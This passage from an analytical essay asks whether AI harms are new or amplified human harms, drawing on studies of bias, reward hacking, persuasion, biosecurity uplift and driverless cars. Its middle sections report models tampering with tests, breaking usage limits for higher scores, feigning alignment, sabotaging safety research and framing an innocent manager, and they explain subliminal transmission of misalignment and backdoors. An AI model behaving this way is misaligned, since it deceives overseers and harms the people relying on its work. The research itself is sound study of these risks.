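| New people, while working with their partner | 56.3% | 51.45% |

The last row counts the answers people gave before they saw their partner's answer to the same picture, so they had absorbed the program's bias and were not just copying its answers. By the final round, they answered "more sad" 61.44% of the time. In the chain of people, chance could explain the small rise in the last row.

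Some of this effect came from what people believed about AI. When their partner disagreed, people changed their answer 33% of the time if the partner was an AI and 11% of the time if it was a person. When the researchers switched the labels, people changed their answer 32% of the time in response to human answers that they thought came from an AI, and 17% in response to an AI's answers that they thought came from a person.

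Misjudging the mood of a crowd does little damage, but the researchers found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed white men. After looking at these pictures, people became more likely to pick a white man from six faces as the probable financial manager, while people who had looked at abstract patterns did not.

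This harm is amplified, because people supplied the direction of the bias and training on noisy answers made it larger. The injury is not new, since people have long lost jobs and loans to skewed judgements. The harm is also avoidable, because in another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments an accurate program made people's judgements more accurate. But people did not notice how much a biased program was affecting them. They said the accurate program had influenced them more, when both had influenced them equally.

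Dohnány and colleagues argue that chatbots and vulnerable users can likewise reinforce each other's beliefs over long conversations, and that in extreme cases this helps bring on symptoms of mental illness. They propose a theory of how the harm could arise but do not measure how often it does.

### Biases that people do not share

Language models also have biases that people seem to lack. In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 285 Americans and several models the same 22 realistic dilemmas. In some, a person's own interest conflicted with the common good, and the models were more altruistic than the people. In others, doing something harmful would have produced a better result overall. People often prefer inaction in such cases, which psychologists call omission bias, and the models preferred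 it more strongly.

Cheung and colleagues report that in a second study, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" whichever way they phrased the question, while the 490 human participants did not. A model with this bias might answer "no" when a nurse asks whether to report a colleague's serious mistake, and "no" again when she asks whether to keep quiet about it, giving her opposite advice about the same situation. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the bias persisted in more natural situations, again only in the models.

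Cheung and colleagues traced the bias to post-training, which often uses human feedback, so people may still have contributed to it. For example, raters may have rewarded models for saying "no" to dangerous requests, and the habit may then have spread to questions where it made no sense. But nobody would have wanted the resulting bias, and it could have arisen without any person having it first.

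Huang (2026) objects in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* that such results do not show shifts in moral judgement. Consistent with this, Marks and colleagues noticed that Claude Haiku 4.5 also leans strongly towards "no" on simple arithmetic questions, which have no moral content. Huang's point matters to anyone who wants to know what values a model has, but it matters less to the nurse, who may follow the advice either way. Bad advice is an old harm, but this cause of it is new. Someone who knows about the cause can protect herself by asking the question both ways round.

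Walter Laurito and colleagues (2025) found that when language models chose between products, academic papers or films, they tended to favour the ones a language model had described over the ones a person had described. Human judges did not favour the model-written descriptions as strongly, so better quality probably does not explain the whole preference.

If employers used such models to read job applications, an applicant who wrote her own letter could lose out to one who asked a chatbot to write it. This would be a new basis for rejection, because employers had no reason to prefer machine-written letters before machines could write them, though people have lost jobs over their accent or handwriting for centuries. Discrimination law might not help her, since it protects people on grounds such as sex and race, not for writing without a chatbot.

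### How a score teaches cheating

In all of these cases, the harm is a by-product of learning to predict or to converse. Reinforcement learning adds a more direct cause, because it makes any high-scoring behaviour more frequent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the basic problem as compression. Developers care about many things, but training needs a simple signal, such as a single number or a pass mark, that leaves out much of what they care about. The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object scored well because of one such omission.

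A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a model solves programming problems honestly in 99 attempts out of 100 and tampers with the test in the other one. Honest attempts pass 40% of the time, and tampering always passes. If each round of training makes a strategy more common in proportion to how often it passes, then after n rounds

(tampering attempts) / (honest attempts) = (1/99) × 2.5ⁿ

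After five rounds, tampering and honest attempts are about equally common. After ten, the model tampers in about 99% of its attempts, even though nobody suggested it. Tampering has the greatest advantage on hard problems, where honest work often fails. It would have no advantage if honest attempts always passed too. The reward also can't strengthen tampering in a model that never tampers, so a lot depends on where the first few tampering attempts come from.

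Khalifa, Khan and colleagues studied this with a number game in *Countdown-Code* (2026). The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and a small program checks its answer. The model can edit both the problem and the checking program, so it can pass without solving anything. The researchers rewarded it for passing and separately recorded whether it had really solved the problem.

The researchers trained eight models in this way, and only two learned to cheat. The others got better at the game. The researchers then repeated the reward training with models that had not learned to cheat, but first trained them on about 15,600 worked examples by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. As is common when preparing such data, they had kept every example that passed the check. About 1.2% of the examples, fewer than 200, had passed only because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution.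 Right after training on these examples, the models still hardly ever cheated. Once the reward training began, several learned to cheat, and two came to cheat on more than 96% of problems. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, still did not learn to cheat.

The models also cheated in different ways. A model that had learned from o4-mini's examples disabled the check, while one that had learned from the reward alone changed the question to one it could answer. The first apparently picked up its method from the examples, but those came from another machine, and this kind of inheritance does not support premise (1), that AI systems get their aims and habits from people. The second had no examples of cheating in its training for the game. It might have read about such tricks in pre-training, since programmers discuss them online, but seven other models had the same opportunity and only one of them learned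 to cheat from the reward.

The harm in such cases is familiar. An employer who pays for working software and gets software that only passes its tests loses what the client of a dishonest contractor loses. People also game targets, as when schools drill pupils for an exam at the expense of their education. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* nevertheless calls the risks from large models "qualitatively new", partly because these models can reason about how they are being evaluated, though pupils can do that too. The way models acquire the habit has no close human counterpart. Training repeats tasks thousands of times and strengthens whatever the model happened to do when it passed.

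### A good score with a missing rule

Cheating of this kind depends on a test that fails to measure the work. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, shows that training on a score that measures the work correctly can still produce misconduct. A small language model had to complete jobs with a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions stated the limit, but the model could exceed it and get more genuine work done. Shen trained one version on the amount of work alone, and another with a penalty whenever it broke a rule.

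| | Before this training | Rewarded for work | Rewarded for work, with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Broke a rule and scored higher than any permitted strategy could | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Work completed (1 = all of it) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

The version without the penalty was more productive, so a manager who checked only its output would have been pleased with it. The problem also arose in another run, where breaking the rules gave the model an advantage in only a quarter of the training tasks. After longer training, the model broke the rules to its advantage in 97.9% of its attempts at a similar task.

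Shen also reports violations on tasks where the original model had shown none, which would be stronger evidence that training had created the behaviour. One such comparison covers nine tasks and 36 attempts, an average of four per task. A model that broke the rules on a task one time in five would show no violations in four attempts about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). So in some of these cases, training may only have made a rare behaviour common.

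The penalty works for the same reason a fine does. If the best strategy that breaks a rule earns V₁ and the best permitted strategy earns V₂, a penalty λ makes the permitted one more attractive when

λ > V₁ − V₂

In Shen's experiments, the software recorded every violation. If a company could detect only one in ten, it would need a penalty ten times as large to get the same average effect, and training might also reward the model for hiding what it did. But what the penalised model learned carried over to 32 unfamiliar tasks in which the rules for evidence changed partway through. It finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the version without the penalty.

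Shen's model does much the same thing as an employee who overspends to meet a target, so neither the harm nor the method is new. The original model sometimes broke the rules too, perhaps because of the text it was trained on. But the reward caused most of the increase in rule-breaking, without any further human examples of overspending. So premise (2), that AI systems cause harms of kinds that people already cause, can hold even where premise (1) does not explain why.

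### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on coding tasks can lead models to much worse behaviour. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that had learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals, and feign agreement with their training. Models trained on insecure code had also shown this kind of emergent misalignment, but in that experiment the researchers had supplied thousands of bad examples. Here the models produced the cheating themselves and the reward strengthened it, although the researchers had helped by describing possible cheats in the instructions.

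Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and rewarded it for passing those tests. They also tested its behavior in other settings. In one scenario, it worked as a trading assistant and learned that the firm would expand the model's role if one more human manager broke the financial rules. The model could make up such a violation and blame an innocent manager.

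The model's misconduct in these tests rose as it learned to cheat on the programming problems, but did not rise in training runs where it never learned to cheat. Every run involved reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to have caused the change.

The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but in the other tests it behaved about as well as models that had never cheated. The reward taught the model to cheat with or without this instruction, so the wider misconduct seems to depend on what cheating suggests about the cheater's character rather than on the act itself.

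If so, the cheating came from the reward, but much of the other bad behavior came from human writing, in which people who cheat are often dishonest in other ways. The persona selection model predicts this result. A harm can then have two sources, and removing either one might prevent it. Developers could repair the faulty tests or change what cheating implies about the cheater.

Jose and Stastny tried to change the implication more permanently. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. Afterwards the model spoke well of cheating and defended that opinion under pressure. When they then let it learn to cheat, the documents made its misconduct worse. Separate runs of this model scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their overall scale of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained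 on the documents.

Jose and Stastny had more success creating an association than breaking one. When other documents linked cheating to particular ethical opinions previously unconnected with it, models that learned to cheat also adopted those opinions. The researchers suggest that the link between cheating and bad character was already too strong for their documents to override. The result also shows that a model's stated opinions may reveal little about what it will learn next.

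It also isn't settled whether inoculation prompting works. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested. Until someone explains why the results differ, the evidence that the misconduct comes from a human-derived character is good but not conclusive.

A false accusation harms the innocent manager equally whoever makes it, but the cause here is much stranger. When a man frames a colleague, his firm may find earlier signs of malice or ambition in how he treated people. Here the earlier sign was a set of badly written programming tests, probably at a different company, where nobody investigating the accusation would think to look.

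### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Anyone who checked carefully could see the cheating examples in Khalifa and colleagues' data. But in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the design and repeats it with smaller models. The researchers make a "teacher" by giving a model an instruction such as "You love cats". The teacher then writes lists of numbers. The researchers remove any output that refers to the trait and train a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. They then ask the student 50 questions that could reveal the trait, such as what its favourite animal is. In experiments of this kind, training on numbers alone often makes the student more likely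 to name the teacher's favourite.

Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher could pass on misalignment as well as a harmless trait such as a liking for cats. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that later studies transferred abilities and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the student may acquire a trait related to the teacher's rather than the same one, which a developer who tested only for the original trait could miss.

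The effect usually requires the teacher and the student to start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps to explain this, and a simplified version of the argument is short. Let Δ be the small change to the original model's internal numbers that turns it into the teacher. For any prompt, this changes the model's output by approximately JΔ, where J records how sensitive the output is to each internal number. The student starts from the original model and learns to reproduce the teacher's output. Its first small training step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ turns a difference in outputs back into a change in the internal numbers. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

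Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

A square cannot be negative, so whatever the prompt is about, the student's step either has some component in the teacher's direction or has none, and it never leads away from the teacher. If the student started from a different model, its J would be different and the product could be negative, so this guarantee would not hold. The argument covers only one small step and does not show how strong the effect will be after many.

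The numbers seem to carry a trace of the trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) followed small models through pre-training and found that as the transfer grew stronger, the teacher's choice of first number became less varied. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. It says the teacher and student need a shared starting point because the student needs the same internal structure to connect the pattern to the same trait.

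Researchers disagree about the mechanism, and some argue that the effect is an artefact of the efficient training method that many of these experiments use. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes this dispute and reports that when each student became the teacher of the next, a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly. It also cites a finding that ordinary language carried a trait between models with different designs, which weakens the condition that teacher and student must share a starting point. If that finding holds up, using an unrelated model as the teacher would protect less than it first appeared to.

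People also pass on attitudes without meaning to. A father who is afraid of dogs may teach his daughter his fear by tensing up whenever one comes near, but a careful observer could see him do it. Someone reading the teacher model's numbers would find nothing about cats. Subliminal learning is therefore new in its causal route, and it defeats the familiar safeguard of reading training material and removing anything objectionable. The result is different for the other two tests, aim and injury. The researchers chose the trait in these experiments, so the aim usually began with people, and the injury depends entirely on which trait is passed on.

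### Errors without a motive

Some failures do not look like the pursuit of any goal, human or otherwise. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, asks how much of AI systems' error is of this kind. If a model attempts the same task many times, its average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Here bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results scatter around their average. Suppose an AI agent should pay a supplier $100. One agent always pays $110, so its bias is 10 and its variance is 0. Another pays $90 half the time and $110 the other half, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 100. Both have an average squared error of 100, but only the first consistently overpays, as it would if overpaying were its goal.

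Hägele and colleagues define *incoherence* as the share of error that comes from variance. They found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were not reliably more coherent, and in several settings they were less so. This suggests that a serious accident involving AI might look more like an industrial accident than a deliberate scheme.

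Premise (1) and its usual alternative don't fit such failures well, because the model neither took an aim from people nor developed an alien one. *AI Deception* draws a related distinction between deception, which benefits the system, and hallucination, in which a model produces nonsense or misreports its source and gains nothing. According to the paper, better data and better-designed models should reduce hallucination, while deception calls for tests that assume the system may be misleading the tester.

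Marks and colleagues would call such errors failed imitation, as they did when a model contradicted itself about 3 + 5 and when models claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscounted the letters in "strawberry". They give the same explanation for why strange strings of characters, which researchers have found by automated search, can make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They compare using such a string to getting an author drunk, so that he writes the character badly.

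This may well be the right account of why the errors occur. Even so, the behaviour itself is not human, and the behaviour is what affects people. If an agent deletes a company's records because its imitation of a careful clerk failed, knowing how clerks behave would not have helped anyone predict the deletion. Premise (2) could then fail even though everything the model was imitating came from people.

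The harm would again be a familiar one, since people also destroy records by accident. Some familiar safeguards should work too. Running the payment task several times would expose the second agent, because its answers would differ, and averaging n independent attempts would divide its variance by n. Neither would help with the first agent, which would pay $110 every time, and both come too late if the first attempt has already sent the money.

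## Comparisons of harm with and without AI

Experiments on training can show where a harmful behaviour comes from, but not whether AI increases the harm people suffer. To find that out, researchers compare outcomes with and without AI.

### What a model adds to an existing danger

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a framework for measuring marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who later wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, were both in the group. They were concerned with open models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, so that the developer can neither watch how people use them nor take them back. The framework has six steps:

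1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what already protects people against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

One of the researchers' two examples was the search for weaknesses in software. Attackers have long used automated tools for this, and defenders use the same tools to find and repair the weaknesses first. The researchers knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model this way, so they judged the marginal risk low. They reached this view in early 2024 and expected such judgements to change as models and defences improved.

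The other example was fake sexual images of real people. These existed before open image models, and one earlier program on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them. But users can adapt an open model to depict a particular woman, and someone with no skill can then run it on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models posed a considerable marginal risk and that there was no easy defence.

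Both are familiar kinds of harm, but only one had grown much. Marginal risk is therefore little help in judging whether a harm is new. The framework also covers only deliberate misuse, where a person supplies the harmful aim, so it cannot test premise (1), that AI systems get their aims from people.

### How the baseline can decide the answer

In its simplest form, the calculation is

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk in the baseline

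Kapoor and colleagues also allow the baseline to be a closed model or a hypothetical situation instead of a world without AI, and developers have begun to compare their models with other AI models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small test, conducted entirely on paper, of whether Reflection's model Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3, an existing model, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help. That conclusion needs some other standard, such as the quality of the plans, because a comparison between two models can show only which one helps more.

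METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, used a similar baseline for a harmless task in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). People using the newer of two Claude models needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older one achieved in eight. This comparison measures how much more the newer model helps than the older one, but not how much either helps compared with working without AI.

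Comparing each new AI model only with the previous one can hide a large cumulative change. As a hypothetical example, if every new model made some kind of attack 20% more likely than the previous model did, each developer could truthfully report a modest increase. After ten releases, however, the attack would be about 6.2 times as likely as at the start (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2).

The moving baseline, which compares a new model with existing AI, is still the right one for deciding whether to release the model, because withholding it protects nobody if criminals can already use an equally capable one. But deciding whether AI adds to the dangers people face requires a comparison with no AI at all. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison made on the day of release can go out of date, because people may later remove an open model's safety training.

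### Novices in a biology laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a note for METR (2026) by one of the researchers behind a later trial. At the time, nobody knew whether a novice could use such knowledge to do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial that tested this. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus. To keep a baseline without AI, the researchers had to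 block AI tools on the first group's devices and network, and four people in that group still admitted to occasional use.

The researchers had decided in advance to count how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result is weak evidence that the models did not help, because hardly anyone in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After seeing the results, they pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.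 People with AI tended to get further through the tasks, though both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The models used in the trial are also old. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports on an analysis of participants' conversations with the models, which found that they often gave wrong advice, including several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. If bad advice caused many of the failures, the need for hands-on skill protects the public less than the trial seemed to show. Some people had taken the trial as evidence that this protection would last however good the advice became.

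Most newer studies have tested people on computer-based tasks rather than laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites one in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Reflection reported in November 2026 that its laboratory trials were at an early stage.

Even a large effect in a laboratory would not translate directly into harm, because an attacker still needs materials, time and a wish to kill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

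If AI did help such a person, both the injury and the aim would be familiar. But premise (3), that societies know how to restrain familiar harms, depends here on a shortage of skill as well as on laws, because few people have ever been able to make a biological weapon. A model that ended the shortage would remove that safeguard without changing anything else about the crime.

### Persuading people better than experts do

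The biology trial tested whether AI can bring a novice closer to an expert's level, while Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI can be more persuasive than experts. The group includes Christopher Summerfield, who had criticised other AI experiments for lacking proper controls.

People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it than humans did.

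| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's advantage in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves, and the researchers paid them to prepare. Most of them later came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they still lost by about four points.

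The researchers then made the AI write at roughly the debaters' speed and length. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI had produced 294 words in less than a second. With these limits, the AI's advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across both people and AI, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

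In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. But five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the charity conversations.

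These experiments measured persuasion rather than manipulation, and persuading someone to give to charity is not wrong. They are still relevant to manipulation, because false claims persuaded people about as much as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims.

Whether superhuman manipulation would be an amplified harm or a new one depends on the test applied. Someone who votes or pays because of an AI's lie loses the same things as someone deceived by a human. In the experiments, the aim was also human, since the researchers told the AI what to argue for. The AI used a method that human debaters use, and the slowed-down version shows that it had no secret technique. All this points to amplification, because doing something better than any human can does not make it a new kind of act.

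The safeguards against persuasion are less secure. People can usually stop to think while a salesman talks and check one or two doubtful claims, but not 37 in 15 minutes. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI system never tires and does not worry about its reputation as a person does. A human swindler has to leave town when people learn his name, and a company that runs an AI persuader also has a reputation to protect, but a criminal using a downloaded model may not. As with salami slicing, the question is whether the larger scale defeats a safeguard. Nobody has yet shown that AI persuasion does this outside paid experiments, where people agreed to sit through a conversation.

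An AI system that persuaded people by finding a different weakness in each listener might more plausibly count as using a new method. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews studies of such tailoring with conflicting results. One found a significant benefit, and another found only a small one.

### Driverless cars

AI can also reduce a familiar harm. Human drivers kill and injure people by speeding, driving drunk and looking at their phones, which driverless cars don't do.

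The best evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In 2024, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared its crashes over 7.1 million miles with estimates for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that they found an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury and a 55% lower rate of crashes reported to the police. The same group's larger study, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest difference was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

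Kusano and his colleagues work for Waymo, but insurance records support their findings. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers did, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo's cars are newer than many human-driven cars, but the reductions were still 86% and 90% when the insurers' comparison used only recent cars with modern driver assistance.

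Deaths are harder to compare because they are so rare. American drivers have about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). If a fleet's true rate is r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is about

e^(−rn)

If a fleet's true rate is r fatal crashes per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one falls to 5% when rn is about 3. Waymo's fleet reached 200 million miles in February 2026. Even if it had driven them all without a fatal crash, the data would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate of 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is slightly worse than the rate for human drivers. The evidence on injuries makes such a rate unlikely, but the record of deaths alone could not rule it out.

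Driverless cars have also failed in ways that crash rates do not capture. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put traffic lights out across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed, and cars stopped at intersections and blocked the traffic behind them. Waymo suspended its service. The power cut also disrupted human drivers, but they did not all depend on the same remote staff.

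An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures happen at the same time. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars spends 0.1% of its time stuck. If the cars get stuck independently, about one is in the way at any moment, and traffic is barely affected. If they all get stuck together, the average is the same, but all 1,000 block the streets for about nine hours a year and none do the rest of the time.

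When every car in a fleet runs the same software, a single flaw can affect all of them. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it while trying to pull over. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars because any of them might have done the same. Shared software also allowed one correction to fix the whole fleet, whereas human drivers can't all be corrected at once.

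Blocked roads and injured pedestrians are old harms, but a failure shared by many cars is a new way of causing them, at least in driving, because human drivers have never all depended on one program. Driverless cars therefore seem to greatly reduce the familiar harm of crashes and add a smaller harm that arises differently. Most people would accept that exchange if crashes fell by 80% and nobody died in a traffic jam, but they would want to know how ambulances would get past stalled cars.

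### Disasters too rare for a trial

Even a very good trial may fail to detect that AI has made the worst harms more likely. Suppose that 1 novice in 100,000 could make a biological weapon unaided, and that AI raised this to 1 in 10,000. If ten million people tried, AI would raise the number of successes from 100 to 1,000, but a trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would have no successes in either group more than 99% of the time. Trials of this size can detect a change in how well ordinary participants do, but a catastrophe may depend on one exceptional person.

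Some AI behaviour, such as subliminal learning between models, has no human rate to compare it with. If the baseline is zero, all the risk is marginal, and researchers have to estimate it directly rather than as a multiple of a human rate. They can do this only for risks they know about. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework does not account for "unknown unknowns", and they leave out AI takeover scenarios. A finding of low marginal risk for known kinds of misuse is therefore poor support for premise (4), that AI adds no new kind of danger.

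Other effects depend on how many people use a system. The total number of crashes depends on miles traveled as well as the crash rate, so safer cars could still cause as many crashes if cheap rides led people to travel much more. With an 80% lower crash rate, people would have to travel five times as many miles, which seems unlikely in most places.

The persuasion experiments have the same difficulty, because each conversation had only one persuader. In an election, both sides could use AI, and their efforts might partly cancel out. AI might also displace human persuaders who were no more honest, and Hackenburg and colleagues think its effect on what people know depends on how accurate it is compared with whatever it replaces. They warn that if both sides relied on the same few models, the companies supplying them could influence the result by deciding which positions the models will argue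 for. An experiment with one persuader per conversation cannot measure that influence.

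## What audits, market studies and risk catalogues show

Audits and market studies come closer to showing what happens when a whole industry adopts similar AI systems, which a trial that gives one person one system cannot show. Some of these audits and studies also reveal how a harm arose, because the researchers could see what a system's makers had trained it to predict or could compare versions of it.

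### A health-care algorithm that predicted spending

Many American hospitals give patients with complicated illnesses extra nursing and appointments. This extra care is expensive, so hospitals use software to help choose who gets it. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used tools, using its inputs and scores and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital.

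The software gave each patient a risk score without using race, and the hospital automatically put forward those in the top 3%. Black patients at that threshold had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, while white patients with the same score had 3.8. If the software had ranked equally sick patients equally, the Black share of the top group would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed care, but the software's makers had trained it to predict each patient's costs for the following year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including poverty, distrust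 of the health system and the way some doctors treat Black patients.

It is natural to ask how much of this bias was inherited and how much came from the technical choice to predict cost. In a simplified version, the score is a mixture of cost and need. Let w be the weight on cost, and let d be the amount by which spending on Black patients falls short of spending on equally sick white patients. Then

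bias = w × d

The bias disappears if either w or d is zero. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 84%. Equal spending in the past would also have removed that bias without any change to the software, so the 84% figure does not separate technical bias from inherited bias. In Friedman and Nissenbaum's terms, a preexisting bias entered through a technical choice, and neither would have caused this harm alone.

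Doctors did little to correct the software's bias. The software referred many patients with lower scores to their own doctors, who could recommend them for the programme. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the sickest at each score level would have given 26.9%. Unequal care was a well-known problem and doctors were checking the software's advice, but most of the bias remained. This counts against premise (3), that societies know how to restrain familiar harms.

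### Ten language models choose between job applicants

In the hospital's case, the researchers could trace the bias to a single target. Language models have no such obvious target for hiring, so Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared the pre-trained and post-trained versions of ten open-weight models, each from a different provider.

In each test, a model read a job vacancy and two invented profiles, and chose which candidate to interview. The researchers changed the name and graduation year on one profile to suggest a different race, sex or age. Each version of each model made 121,600 choices. The table shows how these changes affected a candidate's chance of selection, in percentage points, averaged across the ten models.

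| Change to the profile | After pre-training | Added by post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 instead of under 40 | −2.1 | −3.6 | −5.7 |
| Black instead of white | −0.3 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| Female instead of male | +2.0 | +1.1 | +3.1 |

Just over a third of the penalty for age was already there after pre-training, and post-training added the rest. The penalty grew in eight of the ten models. The change for race is less reliable, because it almost vanishes if two of the models are left out.

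Post-training also contains human material, so the part of the age penalty it adds may be inherited too. For one model, Olmo 3, the researchers could test versions from several stages of post-training. The penalty rose from 5.1 to 10.1 points in the first stage, when a model learns to imitate sample answers, and hardly changed during the later stages, which included reinforcement learning. People may have written their own prejudice into the sample answers. Alternatively, the model may have learned from its pre-training text that employers are reluctant to hire older people, and post-training may have made it use this knowledge more. Post-trained models also paid more attention to how well a candidate fitted the job, so they may have become better at imitating employers in general, including their faults.

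Under either explanation, the prejudice began with people. A third possibility is that the sample answers happened to feature mostly young professionals, in which case nobody may have been prejudiced against older ones. The experiment shows when most of the penalty appeared, but not which explanation is right. Age discrimination is a familiar harm in any case, but a company that looked for its source only in the pre-training text would probably miss most of it.

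### When every employer uses the same screen

Suppose that a well-qualified woman applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects candidates like her 20% of the time. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject her is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and it always gives the same answer, the chance is 0.2, or one in five.

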